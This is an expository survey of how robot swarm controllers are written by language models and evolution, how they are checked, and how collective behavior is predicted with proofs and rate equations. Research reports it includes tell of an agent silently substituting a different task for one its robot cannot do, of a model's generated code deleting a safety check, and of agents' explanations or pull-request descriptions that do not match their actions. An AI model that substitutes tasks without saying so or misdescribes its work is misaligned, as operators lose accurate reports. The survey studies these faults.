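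Garcia Rincon and Ferrante (2025), in *MinionsLLM*, measured what the robots achieved. They trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model to write behavior trees that follow a formal grammar. To make training examples, they first generated empty tree structures from random integers, as in grammatical evolution. In the more successful of the two versions of this method, another language model then invented a task for each structure and filled in the actions and conditions.

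After this training, every tree from the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was valid. In one task, simulated robots had to find scrap parts and take them to a waste area. The largest model's trees scored 100% for picking up scrap, but no model of any size, with or without the training, produced a tree that delivered any. The grammar check could not detect this failure, because a tree that picks up a part and never drops it can still be grammatical.

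### Contracts supplied by the robot

In CommandSwarm, whoever writes the prompt has to know what the robots can do. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), the robot's own software provides this information. The system controls a single robot. A coding agent, a language model that can call other programs, queries the robot for a "contract" that lists the available skills, the permitted types of inner node, and optional templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn.

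The contract also provides much of the information missing from a bare label. For each skill, it gives the parameter types and the conditions under which the skill succeeds, fails or is still running. Before the robot moves, a validation gate checks the tree's syntax, node types, skills and parameters. If the tree fails any check, the agent receives a specific error message and can try again up to five times.

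Salfity and colleagues judged success in simulation by comparing the state of the world before and after each run. These are the results for 60 household tasks with two models, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B:

| Model | Templates | First tree valid | Task accomplished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 98% | 93% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 85% | 50% |
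| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 90% | 83% |

Validity was a good sign of success for Sonnet, but not for Gemma without templates. In 22 of Gemma's 60 tasks without templates, the tree was valid but failed while running, for example because the robot tried to grasp something while its gripper was full. In three others, the tree ran to the end without reaching the goal. The hardest tasks for Gemma had the form "search the pantry, then the fridge, and put the bread on the table". It accomplished none of these without templates and 58% with them.

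The researchers also made ten requests that the robot had no skills for. The agent refused only five to seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. In most other cases it wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. When asked to call the elevator, for example, it had the robot drive to a place and wait. The gate cannot catch this error because it does not compare the tree with the request. A person reading the tree could notice that it contains no action for calling anything. Salfity and colleagues suggest having the agent summarize each tree for the operator before it runs, but they have not yet tried this.

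### Programs for a group

A tree that correctly describes a single robot's behavior also describes the outcome fairly well, but in a swarm, the programs on each robot must together produce the right group behavior. *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates such programs in Python. A language model first turns an instruction such as "surround the prey" into a list of constraints, like keeping a minimum distance from other robots. It then proposes functions by name and description only, with a graph of their dependencies, and writes the simplest functions first.

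A model reviews each function against its constraints, and a conventional program checks the code for errors. The code then runs in simulation, and a model that can interpret images analyzes the video and suggests corrections. Finally, a person can ask in plain words for changes, such as a slightly smaller circle.

Using OpenAI's o1-mini, the system succeeded in 81% of 1,000 simulated trials across ten tasks, including flocking, exploring and forming a line. In a six-task comparison using GPT-4o, it succeeded in 74% of trials, while two earlier code-writing systems succeeded in 40% and 31%. Without the video review, the rate fell to 71%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

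These success rates depend on how the researchers defined success. For the aggregation task, they measured each robot's distance to its nearest neighbor and required the largest of these distances to be below a threshold, so a swarm split into pairs in opposite corners of the arena would count as aggregated.

Ji and colleagues call the resulting code "white-box" and therefore interpretable, but they did not test this with readers. Some of the code runs outside the robots. In the encircling task, a function on a central control station assigns each robot its place on the circle, so someone who read only the robots' code would not learn how they avoid taking the same place.

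### Language models as a source of mutations

A language model can also work inside an evolutionary search. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), the model performs both mutation and crossover by rewriting one program or combining parts of several, and tests determine which programs survive. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) uses a similar method for multi-player games, including one with a sumo robot, and adds a new program to the pool once it wins more than 60% of its games against the programs already there. *Automatic Robot Task Planning by Integrating Large Language Model with Genetic Programming* (2025) uses a language model and genetic programming together to evolve behavior trees.

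None of these projects evolves a controller for a robot swarm. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) comes closer by evolving readable norms for groups of software agents, which it describes as a previously unexplored use of the technique.

A language model could help discover communication, which Cedrata's searches mostly missed, because it could add a signal and the response to it in a single edit. It might also narrow the search by repeatedly proposing the same few ideas. Earlier studies observed this convergence but did not separate the model's effect from that of selection. To isolate the model's effect, *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) has models repeatedly mutate small agent programs without selection.

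In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026), a language model writes the modules, ten behavior nodes for a four-legged robot, and software assembles trees from those that pass a validity check. A reader would have to study each new library to understand its labels, whereas Chocolate's set of modules is fixed.

### New code in the middle of a mission

In *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025) let a swarm replace its program when it gets stuck. The robots organize themselves into a temporary hierarchy under one "brain" robot, which gathers sensor data from the others and can steer the whole formation. The language model can therefore write code for the group's movement directly, without working out which rules for individual robots would produce it.

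The robots had to move forward in a square formation, but their program had no instructions for avoiding obstacles. When the brain robot had been stuck for long enough, it sent DeepSeek R1 a description of the robots, the mission and its current sensor data, with the request "can you check what happened and improve my code?" The brain robot installed the code it received and sent it to the robots directly connected to it, which passed it on.

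Zhu and colleagues ran 20 simulated trials, each with 25 ground robots, nine flying robots and 15 obstacles. The swarm completed the mission in 17 of them. In all three failures, the new code had removed the brain robot's mechanism for detecting stuck robots, so some robots stayed behind while the rest went on.

Reading the new program might not have revealed this fault, because it would have shown a plausible way around obstacles and no sign of the missing check. Comparing it with the old program would have made the deletion obvious. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code that the model may change and code that it may not. An investigator would also need to know which version each robot was running when an accident happened, since new code takes time to spread through the swarm.

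In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), an operator demonstrates hand gestures and describes what the robots should do in response. A language model then writes or edits labeled state machines that link the gestures to the responses. Software compiles every piece of code and returns faulty pieces to the model for correction.

The researchers tested this with DeepSeek v4 Pro, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. In 91.4% of 270 trials, the generated machines gave the robots nearly the same target positions as machines written by hand. Creating new shapes from less detailed descriptions succeeded in about 69% of trials. The comparison used only target positions, so it did not test whether the robots would reach them without blocking one another. In separate trials with 50 simulated robots, three operators completed all their tasks.

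In one demonstration, the operator paused the robots and asked for two new gestures, one to deform the formation vertically and one to deform it horizontally. The code compiled, but both gestures had the same effect. The operator noticed this by watching the robots and described the problem to the model, which fixed it by changing one line. The correction took 25 seconds.

### A model in every robot

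When a language model makes the decisions itself, the prompt is the closest thing to a controller. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) prompts a model to choose between a short and a long path for a simulated ant, with instructions to explore early in the run and aim for roughly a 50/50 split. Anyone can read these instructions, but they do not determine how often the model will choose each path, so measuring that takes many trials.

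Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Foraging*, limit this uncertainty by putting the model inside a readable state machine. Each simulated robot searches for items and brings them to a central zone, using an established algorithm based on the behavior of ants. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini makes the choice at only three points:

| Situation | Options |
|---|---|
| The robot has just delivered an item | Return to where it found the item, follow another robot's virtual trail, or search somewhere new |
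| The robot has returned empty-handed | The same three |
| The robot has searched in vain for 60 seconds, and every 30 seconds after that | Keep searching or return to the center |

The original algorithm makes the choice after a delivery with a formula. If the robot counted c items around its last find, the probability that it returns there is

P = e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᶜ/c!),

where λ is a setting that a genetic algorithm has tuned. With λ = 4, a robot that counted two items returns with a probability of 24%, and one that counted six with 89%. A reader can therefore predict how the choice depends on what the robot saw. In the new version, the diagram still shows where a robot may go next, but no formula gives the odds. This is much like the living-wall robots described earlier, in which a trained network switches between readable behaviors.

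Li and colleagues tested the model's choices in 36 combinations of team size, arena size and item layout. Robots using those choices collected more items than robots running the original algorithm in 33 of the combinations, and an average of 70% more across all 36. The advantage was largest when items lay in clusters (142%) and smallest when they were scattered at random (19%). Part of the advantage arose because tuned settings are hard to transfer, and the researchers had tuned the original algorithm for only one of the 36 combinations. Tuning it for each would have taken about 21,600 hours.

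If the model's answer is late, garbled or not among the permitted options, the robot falls back on the original algorithm. This happened only three times in 53,189 calls. Each robot made about one call per minute, and a call took 6.6 seconds on average, which is acceptable for choosing a destination but far too slow for avoiding a collision.

### What validators establish

All these systems check the model's output, but each check lets some kinds of fault through:

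| System | What it checks | A fault that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nazzari and colleagues | Whether the code compiles | Two gestures have the same effect |
| Majeed and Majid | Syntax and permitted nodes | Permitted actions come in the wrong order |
| Salfity and colleagues | Syntax, permitted nodes, skills and parameters | The tree performs a different task from the one requested |
| Ji and colleagues | Constraints, syntax and a video of the simulation | The review overlooks a problem, or the problem does not occur in the video |
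| Li and colleagues | Whether each choice is on a list | The choice is permitted but poor |

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests whether a behavior tree satisfies a statement in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about the order of events. This is a stronger check than the grammar check in MinionsLLM, which could not cover a statement such as "whenever the robot picks up a part, it eventually drops it in the waste area". Someone has to think of the statement first, and a result about dropping parts also depends on assumptions about the arena.

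Statements about the whole swarm are harder to check. Suppose a model writes the rule "stop only beside a robot that has already stopped" for a swarm that should gather in one place. The rule has correct syntax, uses permitted actions and works as written on each robot, but no robot would ever stop first. To find such a fault, the software has to check all the robots together. One option is statistical model checking, which uses many simulated runs to estimate how likely a property is to hold. *Adaptive Code Generation for Controlling Robots* (2026) describes earlier work that used this method to find unexpected deadlocks in robot swarms.

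### Do the names and explanations match the code?

Controllers written by a language model usually come with helpful names and comments, which evolved controllers lack. But in GenSwarm, the model names and describes each function before writing it, so the name records what the function is meant to do. In a swarm, the name may also refer to a result that no single robot can achieve. For example, a function called "surround_prey" could only set one robot's speed and direction, and whether the prey is surrounded would depend on the other robots.

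Most tests of whether such text matches the code come from ordinary software, and their results are fairly encouraging. In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), an automatic classifier flagged 15% of human-written comments as inconsistent with the code, but at most 4% of comments from each of six language models, and only 0.5% of those from GPT-4-Turbo. Human comments probably do worse partly because programmers change the code and forget to update the comments. The same could happen when a model edits a controller many times. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also finds that agents' descriptions of their changes closely resemble the changes. But it measures textual similarity, so a description that confuses "toward neighbors" with "away from neighbors" could still score well.

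*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) points out that agents write pull request descriptions without human oversight, so misleading ones could appear in large numbers. In *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*, Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026) see a similar risk in the training data of BTGenBot, which writes behavior trees. Its developers collected 600 trees designed by people and generated the descriptions afterwards. If a description is wrong, a model trained on it learns to write the wrong tree when given that description.

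Wrong names can also mislead a model that reviews or explains code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that misleading names shifted models' output toward what the names suggested. Renaming a function harmed summaries more than renaming a parameter or variable, even though function names appeared least often. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o traced a short program correctly, then gave a wrong answer that agreed with a false comment. This is a concern for systems like GenSwarm, where one model reviews functions that another has named. A simple precaution would be to replace all names with neutral ones before the review and see whether the verdict changes.

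Explanations of a robot's decisions have been tested less. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) warns that a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to follow the reasoning of the behavior tree it describes. This can be hard to judge, as in a published example from LLM-Foraging, in which the model gives a reason for each choice. A robot returns to its last site because, according to the model, many items were nearby, there were no trails to follow and the robot "is set to use site fidelity", meaning to return to places where it found items. The first two reasons match the published prompt, but the prompt contains no such setting. The setting may have been in a longer version of the prompt, or the model may have made it up. The robot acts only on the choice, and the reason is recorded in a log.

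*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* argues that an explanation needs to be only faithful enough to be useful, just as people manage with a rough idea of what their pets are thinking. Such an explanation may be enough for someone working next to a robot who wants to know roughly where it is heading. An accident investigator needs more. If the language model wrote a controller, the investigator can ignore the explanation and run the controller on the logged sensor readings. If the model made the decision itself, the investigator can only rerun the prompt, perhaps with one detail changed, and see how often the model makes the same choice.

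## What one robot's rules leave undetermined about the swarm

A reader who understands every line of a controller knows what a robot will do in response to any set of sensor readings. But the text does not determine which readings the robot will get, because those depend on the other robots, the arena and the starting positions.

Let P stand for the positions and headings of all the robots and E for the arena. Robot i gets the readings xᵢ = hᵢ(P, E) and responds with the action

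aᵢ = π(xᵢ).

A robot's action changes P and therefore what other robots sense next. The controller is only the function π, so to predict what the swarm will do, a reader also needs to know the sensors h, the physics of movement, the number of robots, where they start and the arena.

This is why the evolved tree did not reveal that two robots would push the frisbee better than one, and why the rules of the robots on the slope did not show how evenly they would split the work. These evolved controllers were fairly complicated, but the same problem arises with a controller simple enough to memorize in a minute.

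### Four numbers that gather a swarm

Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, gave each e-puck a single sensor that detects whether another robot is directly ahead, but not how far away it is. The robot has no memory and does no arithmetic. Its whole controller consists of four wheel speeds, given as fractions of the maximum, with negative numbers for reverse:

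(−0.7, −1, 1, −1).

The first two numbers are the speeds of the left and right wheels when no robot is in sight, and the last two apply when there is one. In words:

1. If no robot is in sight, reverse clockwise around a circle with a radius of 14.45 centimeters.
2. If a robot is in sight, turn clockwise on the spot.

Neither rule steers a robot toward another robot, yet the swarm gathers into a cluster. Gauci and colleagues found the four numbers in the rules by trying 21 values for each. They ran 100 simulations of ten robots for each of the 194,481 combinations.

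For one moving robot and one that stands still, geometry explains the result. Each time the moving robot catches sight of the other, it turns until it loses sight of it again. This turn shifts the center of its circle toward the other robot. If the center was at a distance d, the new distance is

d′ = √(d² − 4Rr),

where R is the radius of the circle and r the radius of the standing robot, 3.7 centimeters. Each lap therefore reduces d² by about 214 square centimeters. From a distance of 50 centimeters, the robots meet within ten laps, which take less than a minute and a half.

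For larger groups, Gauci and colleagues had no proof and relied on tests:

| Robots | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One moving, one standing still | Proof | They always meet |
| Two moving | Proof, with a gap | They usually meet |
| 100 to 1,000 | 100 simulations for each of ten swarm sizes | A single cluster every time |
| 40 | 30 trials with real e-pucks, 15 minutes each | A single cluster in 27 trials |

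In two of the other three trials, one robot was left out. In the third, the swarm split into groups of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the researchers restarted the robots.

The videos showed how large groups come together. Small clusters form quickly and then travel. A robot at the edge of a cluster that sees no other cluster while turning often moves to a different part of the edge, where another cluster may come into view. As many robots do this, the whole cluster moves slowly toward the other one. This movement, which Gauci and colleagues compare to convection, would be very hard to foresee from the two rules.

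### Starting positions that fail

The controller does not gather robots from every starting position, although the tests suggested that it would do so for any number of robots. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (Daymude, Harasha and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which robots start in pairs, back to back. Each robot sees no other robot and tries to reverse, but its partner blocks it. If the robots move exactly as the rule prescribes, separate pairs stay apart forever.

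*Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation* (Steinberg and Solovey, 2025) then identified the gap in the proof for two moving robots. The robots can follow the same circle at the same speed without ever seeing each other. They failed to meet in 4.24% of 10,000 simulations from random starting positions.

Steinberg and Solovey also proved that no choice of the four numbers works for every swarm size and every starting position. A robot with fixed wheel speeds can do only six things: drive straight forward, drive straight backward, curve forward, curve backward, turn on the spot, or stand still. With one of these for each sensor reading, there are 36 types of controller, and for each type the proof gives a starting arrangement from which it fails. The proof assumes noise-free sensors and motors, wheels that don't slip, and robots that can't push each other.

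In one of the 36 types, a robot turns on the spot until it sees another robot, then drives straight at it. This is probably the rule most people would write first. Steinberg and Solovey proved that it always works for two robots. With four, it can fail because the robots may form two pairs, with each robot facing and seeing only its partner. Driving straight at a visible robot was also not the best choice in the original search with ten robots, which Gauci and colleagues call somewhat counterintuitive.

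### Small changes to the rule

Changing the first number from −0.7 to −1 makes a robot that sees nobody reverse in a straight line, and controllers of this kind did poorly in the search. Changing it to −0.18 shrinks the circle to a radius of 3.67 centimeters, slightly less than the robot's radius, so two robots can no longer share a circle. With this value, the robots met in all 10,000 of Steinberg and Solovey's simulations, although the researchers have no proof that this always happens.

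Other rules for the same kind of sensor have quite different effects. Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, studied the last two rules in this table:

| If a robot is in view | Otherwise | What the swarm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the spot | Reverse in a circle | Gather |
| Drive forward, turning left | Drive forward, turning right | Form a rotating circle, known as milling |
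| Reverse in a straight line | Turn on the spot | Spread out evenly |

A reader might guess the last outcome, since each robot backs away from what it sees, but milling is much harder to guess. In *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues used evolution to find a similar controller that makes robots push objects together.

In simulation, the same milling rule produced six different results depending on the settings, including a stable circle, a distorted oval, a clump of colliding robots and a swarm that broke into separate groups.

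### Where the uncertainty comes from

Even specialists can mispredict a swarm's behavior because of feedback between robots. Aaron Becker, a roboticist, conjectured that robots using Gauci and colleagues' rule would circle symmetrically forever if they started in a ring. Daymude and colleagues simulated this with three, five and ten robots. The swarms did oscillate, but they contracted until they were almost as compact as possible.

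The number of robots can matter as much as the rule. Vega and colleagues tested milling with real robots that had a 50-degree field of view. Six robots kept circling. With seven, the circle formed but gradually broke apart, although the simulation had predicted that it would last.

A rough calculation suggests why. In an evenly spaced circle of N robots, the next robot is 180/N degrees off each robot's direction of travel. The field of view extends 25 degrees to each side, and as long as the next robot stays outside it, every robot keeps turning right and the circle persists. With six robots, the next one is at 30 degrees, well out of view. With seven, it is at 25.7 degrees, so a small steering error is enough to bring it into view and make the robot behind it turn left, out of the circle.

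Density has a similar effect. Gauci and colleagues simulated 100 robots in a ten-meter square with different sensor ranges. Shortening the range to 30% of the square's diagonal made almost no difference, but at 10% the robots ended up nearly as scattered as if they had never moved. The real e-pucks could see about 1.5 meters, a third of the diagonal of their arena. The same sensors would cover only about a tenth of the ten-meter square's diagonal, so the successful trials with 40 robots do not show that the same robots would gather in a larger space.

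Physical contact can help or hinder gathering. Real e-pucks don't stay stuck back to back, because they slip and push past each other. But Steinberg and Solovey also simulated a ring of robots around a central one, using the controller with −0.18, and the swarm gathered less often when they made collisions bouncier. They think bouncing helps the ring close more evenly and trap the robot inside.

A little randomness frees deadlocked robots, but too much prevents them from gathering. In Daymude and colleagues' simulations, the swarm coped well when up to 5% of sensor readings were wrong, but with much higher error rates it seldom gathered within five minutes. Gauci and colleagues found that 100 robots tolerated far more errors, probably in part because they had 30 minutes to gather.

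Finally, the swarm may end up in an environment that the designers never tested. The e-puck's sensor detects anything dark, not robots specifically, and the researchers put black skirts on the robots and used an arena with white walls. In a room with a dark cabinet, a robot would treat the cabinet as another robot, and a reader could not tell this from the rule "if a robot is in sight".

### How hard the question is in general

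Computer scientists have studied whether software could answer the question instead: given the controllers, will the group reach a certain state?

Wareham and Vardy (2022), in *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams*, consider a case with no uncertainty, in which the robots are state machines that move in step on a grid and never make errors. The problem is to decide, from the grid, the controllers and the starting squares, whether the team will build a given structure in a given place. Wareham and Vardy prove that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Simulation would eventually give the answer, but the team may go through an enormous number of arrangements first. Some restricted versions of the problem are much easier.

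*Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022) extends such results to approximate methods. *Viable Algorithmic Options for Designing Reactive Robot Swarms* (2018) proves that, for a grid version of Gauci and colleagues' controllers, no efficient method can find a working controller for every task and environment. This includes evolutionary search if it must succeed with high probability.

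Part of the difficulty comes from obstacles and movement rather than the robots' rules. The robots in *Particle Computation* (2014) have no controllers and all follow the same external signal. Finding the shortest series of signals that brings them into a given arrangement among fixed obstacles is still PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

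The question becomes even harder if the answer has to cover arenas of every size. Aminof, Murano and colleagues (2016) prove in *Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems in Parameterised Grid-Environments* that it is then undecidable even for one robot on an empty grid, meaning no algorithm can always answer it correctly. The robot is a state machine that can move one square at a time and detect the edges of the grid. Its distances from two edges can store two numbers. Each step adds or subtracts one, and touching an edge shows that a number is zero. On a large enough grid, the robot can therefore run any computer program, so predicting what it will do would require predicting whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

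The problem becomes decidable, even for several robots, if the number of obstacles is bounded and the robots use only relative movements, such as "go east until you pass this wall". Without either restriction, it is undecidable.

These results rule out a general tool that could take any readable controller and quickly determine what the swarm will do. They don't favor neural networks, which are no easier to analyze. They also concern the worst case, so they don't show that a particular swarm is hard to predict, and tools for particular cases do exist. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) presents a method for calculating a region that contains every state a swarm could reach. The method could prove some properties in tightly controlled settings but had trouble with wider ranges of starting positions.

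### What a reader can still foresee

Some rules do make the collective behavior obvious. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) describes a milling controller that multiplies two terms, one that drives the robot around a target and one that maintains its angular distance from its neighbors. Anyone who understands the terms can see that the robots will form a rotating circle. However, these robots must measure the relative positions of the target and their neighbors, while the simpler milling rule needs only a binary sensor reading.

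Many other rules follow familiar patterns. If every robot moves toward its neighbors, an experienced designer will expect clusters, and if every robot also drifts northeast, the clusters will probably do the same. Cedrata's human designers likewise planned for robots to signal to one another, although they could check their ideas in a simulator.

A controller can also have a recognizable effect on the swarm when conditions stay the same. Alharthi and colleagues compared pairs of simulated swarms, always with 20 robots in the same arena. Two swarms with different controllers typically differed more on measures of movement, density and spread than two runs of the same controller. The comparison provides little evidence about what happens when the number of robots or the arena changes.

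Readable rules are especially useful for finding failures. Daymude and colleagues could construct the back-to-back deadlock by thinking through what a robot does when it sees nobody. Steinberg and Solovey could work through every type of controller because there were only 36. Nobody could work through EvoStick's networks this way, because their wheel speeds vary continuously with 24 inputs.

A tester can also use the rules to decide what to vary. Gauci and colleagues' rule depends on seeing other robots and on reversing without looking, so a tester should try shorter sensor ranges, dark objects, crowded starts and robots placed back to back. Vega and colleagues make such tests systematic with phase diagrams, which chemists use to show the temperatures and pressures at which water is solid, liquid or gas. In the swarm versions, the axes are quantities such as the number of robots and their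 field of view, and the color shows how many of ten simulations produced the behavior.

If one of an engineer's eight robots fails to start, the diagram shows whether seven should still work, without any new simulations. For the rule that spreads robots out, the number of robots and the field of view mattered, but speed and turning rate made no difference. Eight real robots spread out successfully in every trial. But each diagram shows only two quantities, which the researchers chose by hand. A diagram can also be wrong near the edge of a region, as it was for the seven milling robots. For some controllers, equations for the whole group can provide similar guidance without simulating every robot.

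### What swarm experts ask

Someone who has to explain a failure needs to know what happened between the robots, as well as their rules. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, sent a questionnaire to people who work on swarms and analyzed the answers of 26. In the scenario, a swarm of drones searches for survivors after a hurricane. In one failure it suddenly stops on the way, and in another it misses some of the casualties. The experts suggested explanations and wrote down what they would ask to find the fault:

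| Topic | Explanations | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Assignment of robots to tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 |

Typical questions were how many robots had detected the casualties and how much of the swarm shared the same view. Only 5 of the 100 explanations were about architecture and design, the category where the controller's own rules mainly belong. One of the five was that the probability of switching between states was fixed, which a reader could find in a state machine.

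The low number does not prove that experts have little use for readable controllers. The questionnaire described what the drones did but included no controller, and the scenario involved human operators who plan routes and assign tasks. If the experts had seen a state machine, they might have asked more about its transitions. Still, they could not answer most of their questions from even a perfectly readable controller, because the answers depend on what individual robots sensed and communicated during the mission.

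The experts also warned that explanations become much more complicated as the swarm grows, and that an operator in an emergency may have no time to read them. They suggested summaries for the whole swarm instead of separate reports from every robot. When communication is poor, an explanation may also describe a state that the swarm has already left. One expert thought it might be better not to show operators such outdated explanations.

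## Predicting the swarm from its state machine with rate equations and Markov models

A robot's state machine limits what the robot can be doing at any moment, although we can't predict the robot's sensor readings from it. For example, a robot running the naive aggregation program is either wandering or standing still. Because of this limit, a macroscopic model can include only the number of robots in each state, and not their positions, so a swarm of 2,000 needs no more equations than a swarm of 20.

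### From arrows to flows

To build a macroscopic model, an engineer keeps the boxes of the state diagram and writes in each one the number of robots in that state. Each arrow becomes a flow of robots from one state to another. If 12 robots are in a state and each has a 5% chance per second of leaving along a certain arrow, an average of 0.6 robots per second leave that way. The number in a box changes by the inflows minus the outflows. This gives a rate equation in continuous time and a difference equation in fixed time steps.

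Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon, in *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems*, begin with a robot that searches until it meets an obstacle, spends T time steps avoiding it, and then resumes its search. If p is the chance of meeting an obstacle in one step, the number of searching robots S changes as follows:

S(k + 1) = S(k) − p·S(k) + p·S(k − T).

The second term stands for the robots that have just met an obstacle, and the third for those that have finished avoiding one. S settles at N / (1 + pT), where N is the size of the swarm. For four robots in a small arena, p = 0.63 and T = 2, so 44% of the robots are searching at any time.

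A reader can find the searching and avoiding states in the controller, but not p, which depends on the arena. Martinoli and colleagues estimate such probabilities from geometry. Their robots detect a stick within 6.4 centimeters, and the arena has a radius of 40 centimeters. The chance of finding a particular stick in one step is the detection area divided by the arena's area, which is (6.4/40)², or about 2.6%. A step lasts 1.26 seconds, the time a robot needs to sweep an area equal to its detection area.

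### Two gathering spots

In the search example, the robots don't affect one another. The following model adds such an influence. N robots search an arena with two identical spots. A robot that finds a spot stops there, and the more robots are on the spot, the less likely each one is to leave. With x₁ and x₂ robots on the spots and s = N − x₁ − x₂ still searching, the equations are

dx₁/dt = a·s − b·exp(−c·x₁)·x₁,

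dx₂/dt = a·s − b·exp(−c·x₂)·x₂.

Here a is the rate at which a searching robot finds a given spot, b is the rate at which a robot leaves when other robots have no influence on it, and c determines how strongly the presence of other robots keeps it in place. Chocolate could assemble a similar machine from the modules exploration, stop, black-floor and inverted-neighbor-count. The inverted-neighbor-count curve falls almost exponentially once the number of neighbors is well above the curve's halfway point.

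Because the spots are identical, the equations always allow an even split, but the split may not last. The total outflow from a spot, b·x·exp(−c·x), rises until x reaches 1/c and then falls. With fewer than 1/c robots on each spot, the fuller spot loses more robots per second than the other one, so a small difference shrinks. With more than 1/c, the fuller spot loses fewer and the difference grows. In symbols, a small difference d between two spots with about x robots each changes at the rate

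dd/dt = b·exp(−c·x)·(c·x − 1)·d,

which has the same sign as d when x is greater than 1/c.

For a = b and c = 0.2, the critical number is five robots per spot. The equations then settle at these values:

| Robots | Fuller spot | Other spot | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 19.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An engineer who used this model for ten robots would conclude that the controller divides the swarm, but the result for twenty robots shows the same state machine gathering it.

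The even split becomes unstable when N exceeds

(2 + b/(a·e)) / c,

where e is about 2.718. This is 11.8 robots for a = b. If the spots were twice as hard to find, the threshold would rise only to 13.7, so a rough estimate of a may be enough to predict which kind of outcome to expect. If they were ten times as hard to find, it would rise to 28, and even twenty robots would split evenly.

### Small swarms as Markov chains

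Rate equations describe averages, so they can predict 4.1 robots on a spot. A Markov chain uses whole numbers of robots and treats each change as random. The state of the swarm is the pair (x₁, x₂), and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A swarm of ten robots has 66 possible states.

Suppose that a and b are both 0.1 per second and that each time step lasts 0.1 seconds. With four robots on each spot and two searching, the next step can go as follows:

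| Next state | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | A robot stops on the first spot | 0.1 × 2 × 0.1 = 2.0% |
| (4, 5) | A robot stops on the second spot | 2.0% |
| (3, 4) | A robot leaves the first spot | 0.1 × e^(−0.8) × 4 × 0.1 = 1.8% |
| (4, 3) | A robot leaves the second spot | 1.8% |
| (4, 4) | Nothing changes | 92.4% |

The table ignores the small chance of two changes in the same step.

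From these probabilities one can calculate how much time the swarm spends in each state in the long run. When a = b, the share of time in state (x₁, x₂) is proportional to

N! / (x₁! x₂! s!) × exp(c·[x₁(x₁ + 1) + x₂(x₂ + 1)] / 2).

The first factor counts the ways to distribute the robots, which favors even distributions. The second favors crowding on one spot.

For twenty robots, the chain agrees with the rate equations, and one spot holds at least 17 robots about 95% of the time. For ten, the even split that the rate equations predict is about right as an average over many runs, but a single swarm would often look lopsided. One spot holds seven or more robots 42% of the time, and the two spots are within one robot of each other only 20% of the time.

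*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) uses both kinds of model for robots that choose between two options. Rate equations show where the swarm tends to settle, and master equations describe how the probability of each possible number of robots favoring an option changes over time in a finite swarm.

### Pulling sticks in pairs

In a classic test of macroscopic models, Khepera robots, which are small and wheeled with grippers, pull sticks out of the ground. Each stick is too long for one robot to pull out alone, so a robot that finds one lifts it halfway and waits. If a second robot grips the stick in time, they pull it out together. Otherwise, the first robot lets go and resumes its search. The designer must choose how long a robot waits.

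*Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes this task with rate equations. The main quantities are the rates at which a searching robot meets a free stick or a waiting robot, and the rate at which waiting robots give up. Martinoli and colleagues use difference equations, which represent a fixed waiting time more directly. They first reduce the controller to two states, searching and gripping, and find that a best waiting time exists only if the number of robots per stick is below

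2 / (1 + R),

where R is the fraction of directions from which a second robot can recognize a stick that another robot is holding. For the Khepera, R is 0.35, so the limit is 1.48 robots per stick. With 16 sticks in an arena with a radius of 80 centimeters, the formula for the best waiting time gives these values:

| Robots | Robots per stick | Best waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 17 seconds |
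| 16 | 1.0 | 30 seconds |
| 24 | 1.5 | As long as possible |

If robots are scarce and never let go, each one ends up holding its own stick and none is free to help. According to the formula, waiting forever becomes the best strategy only when robots outnumber sticks by some margin, because a second robot often approaches from the wrong side and fails to help.

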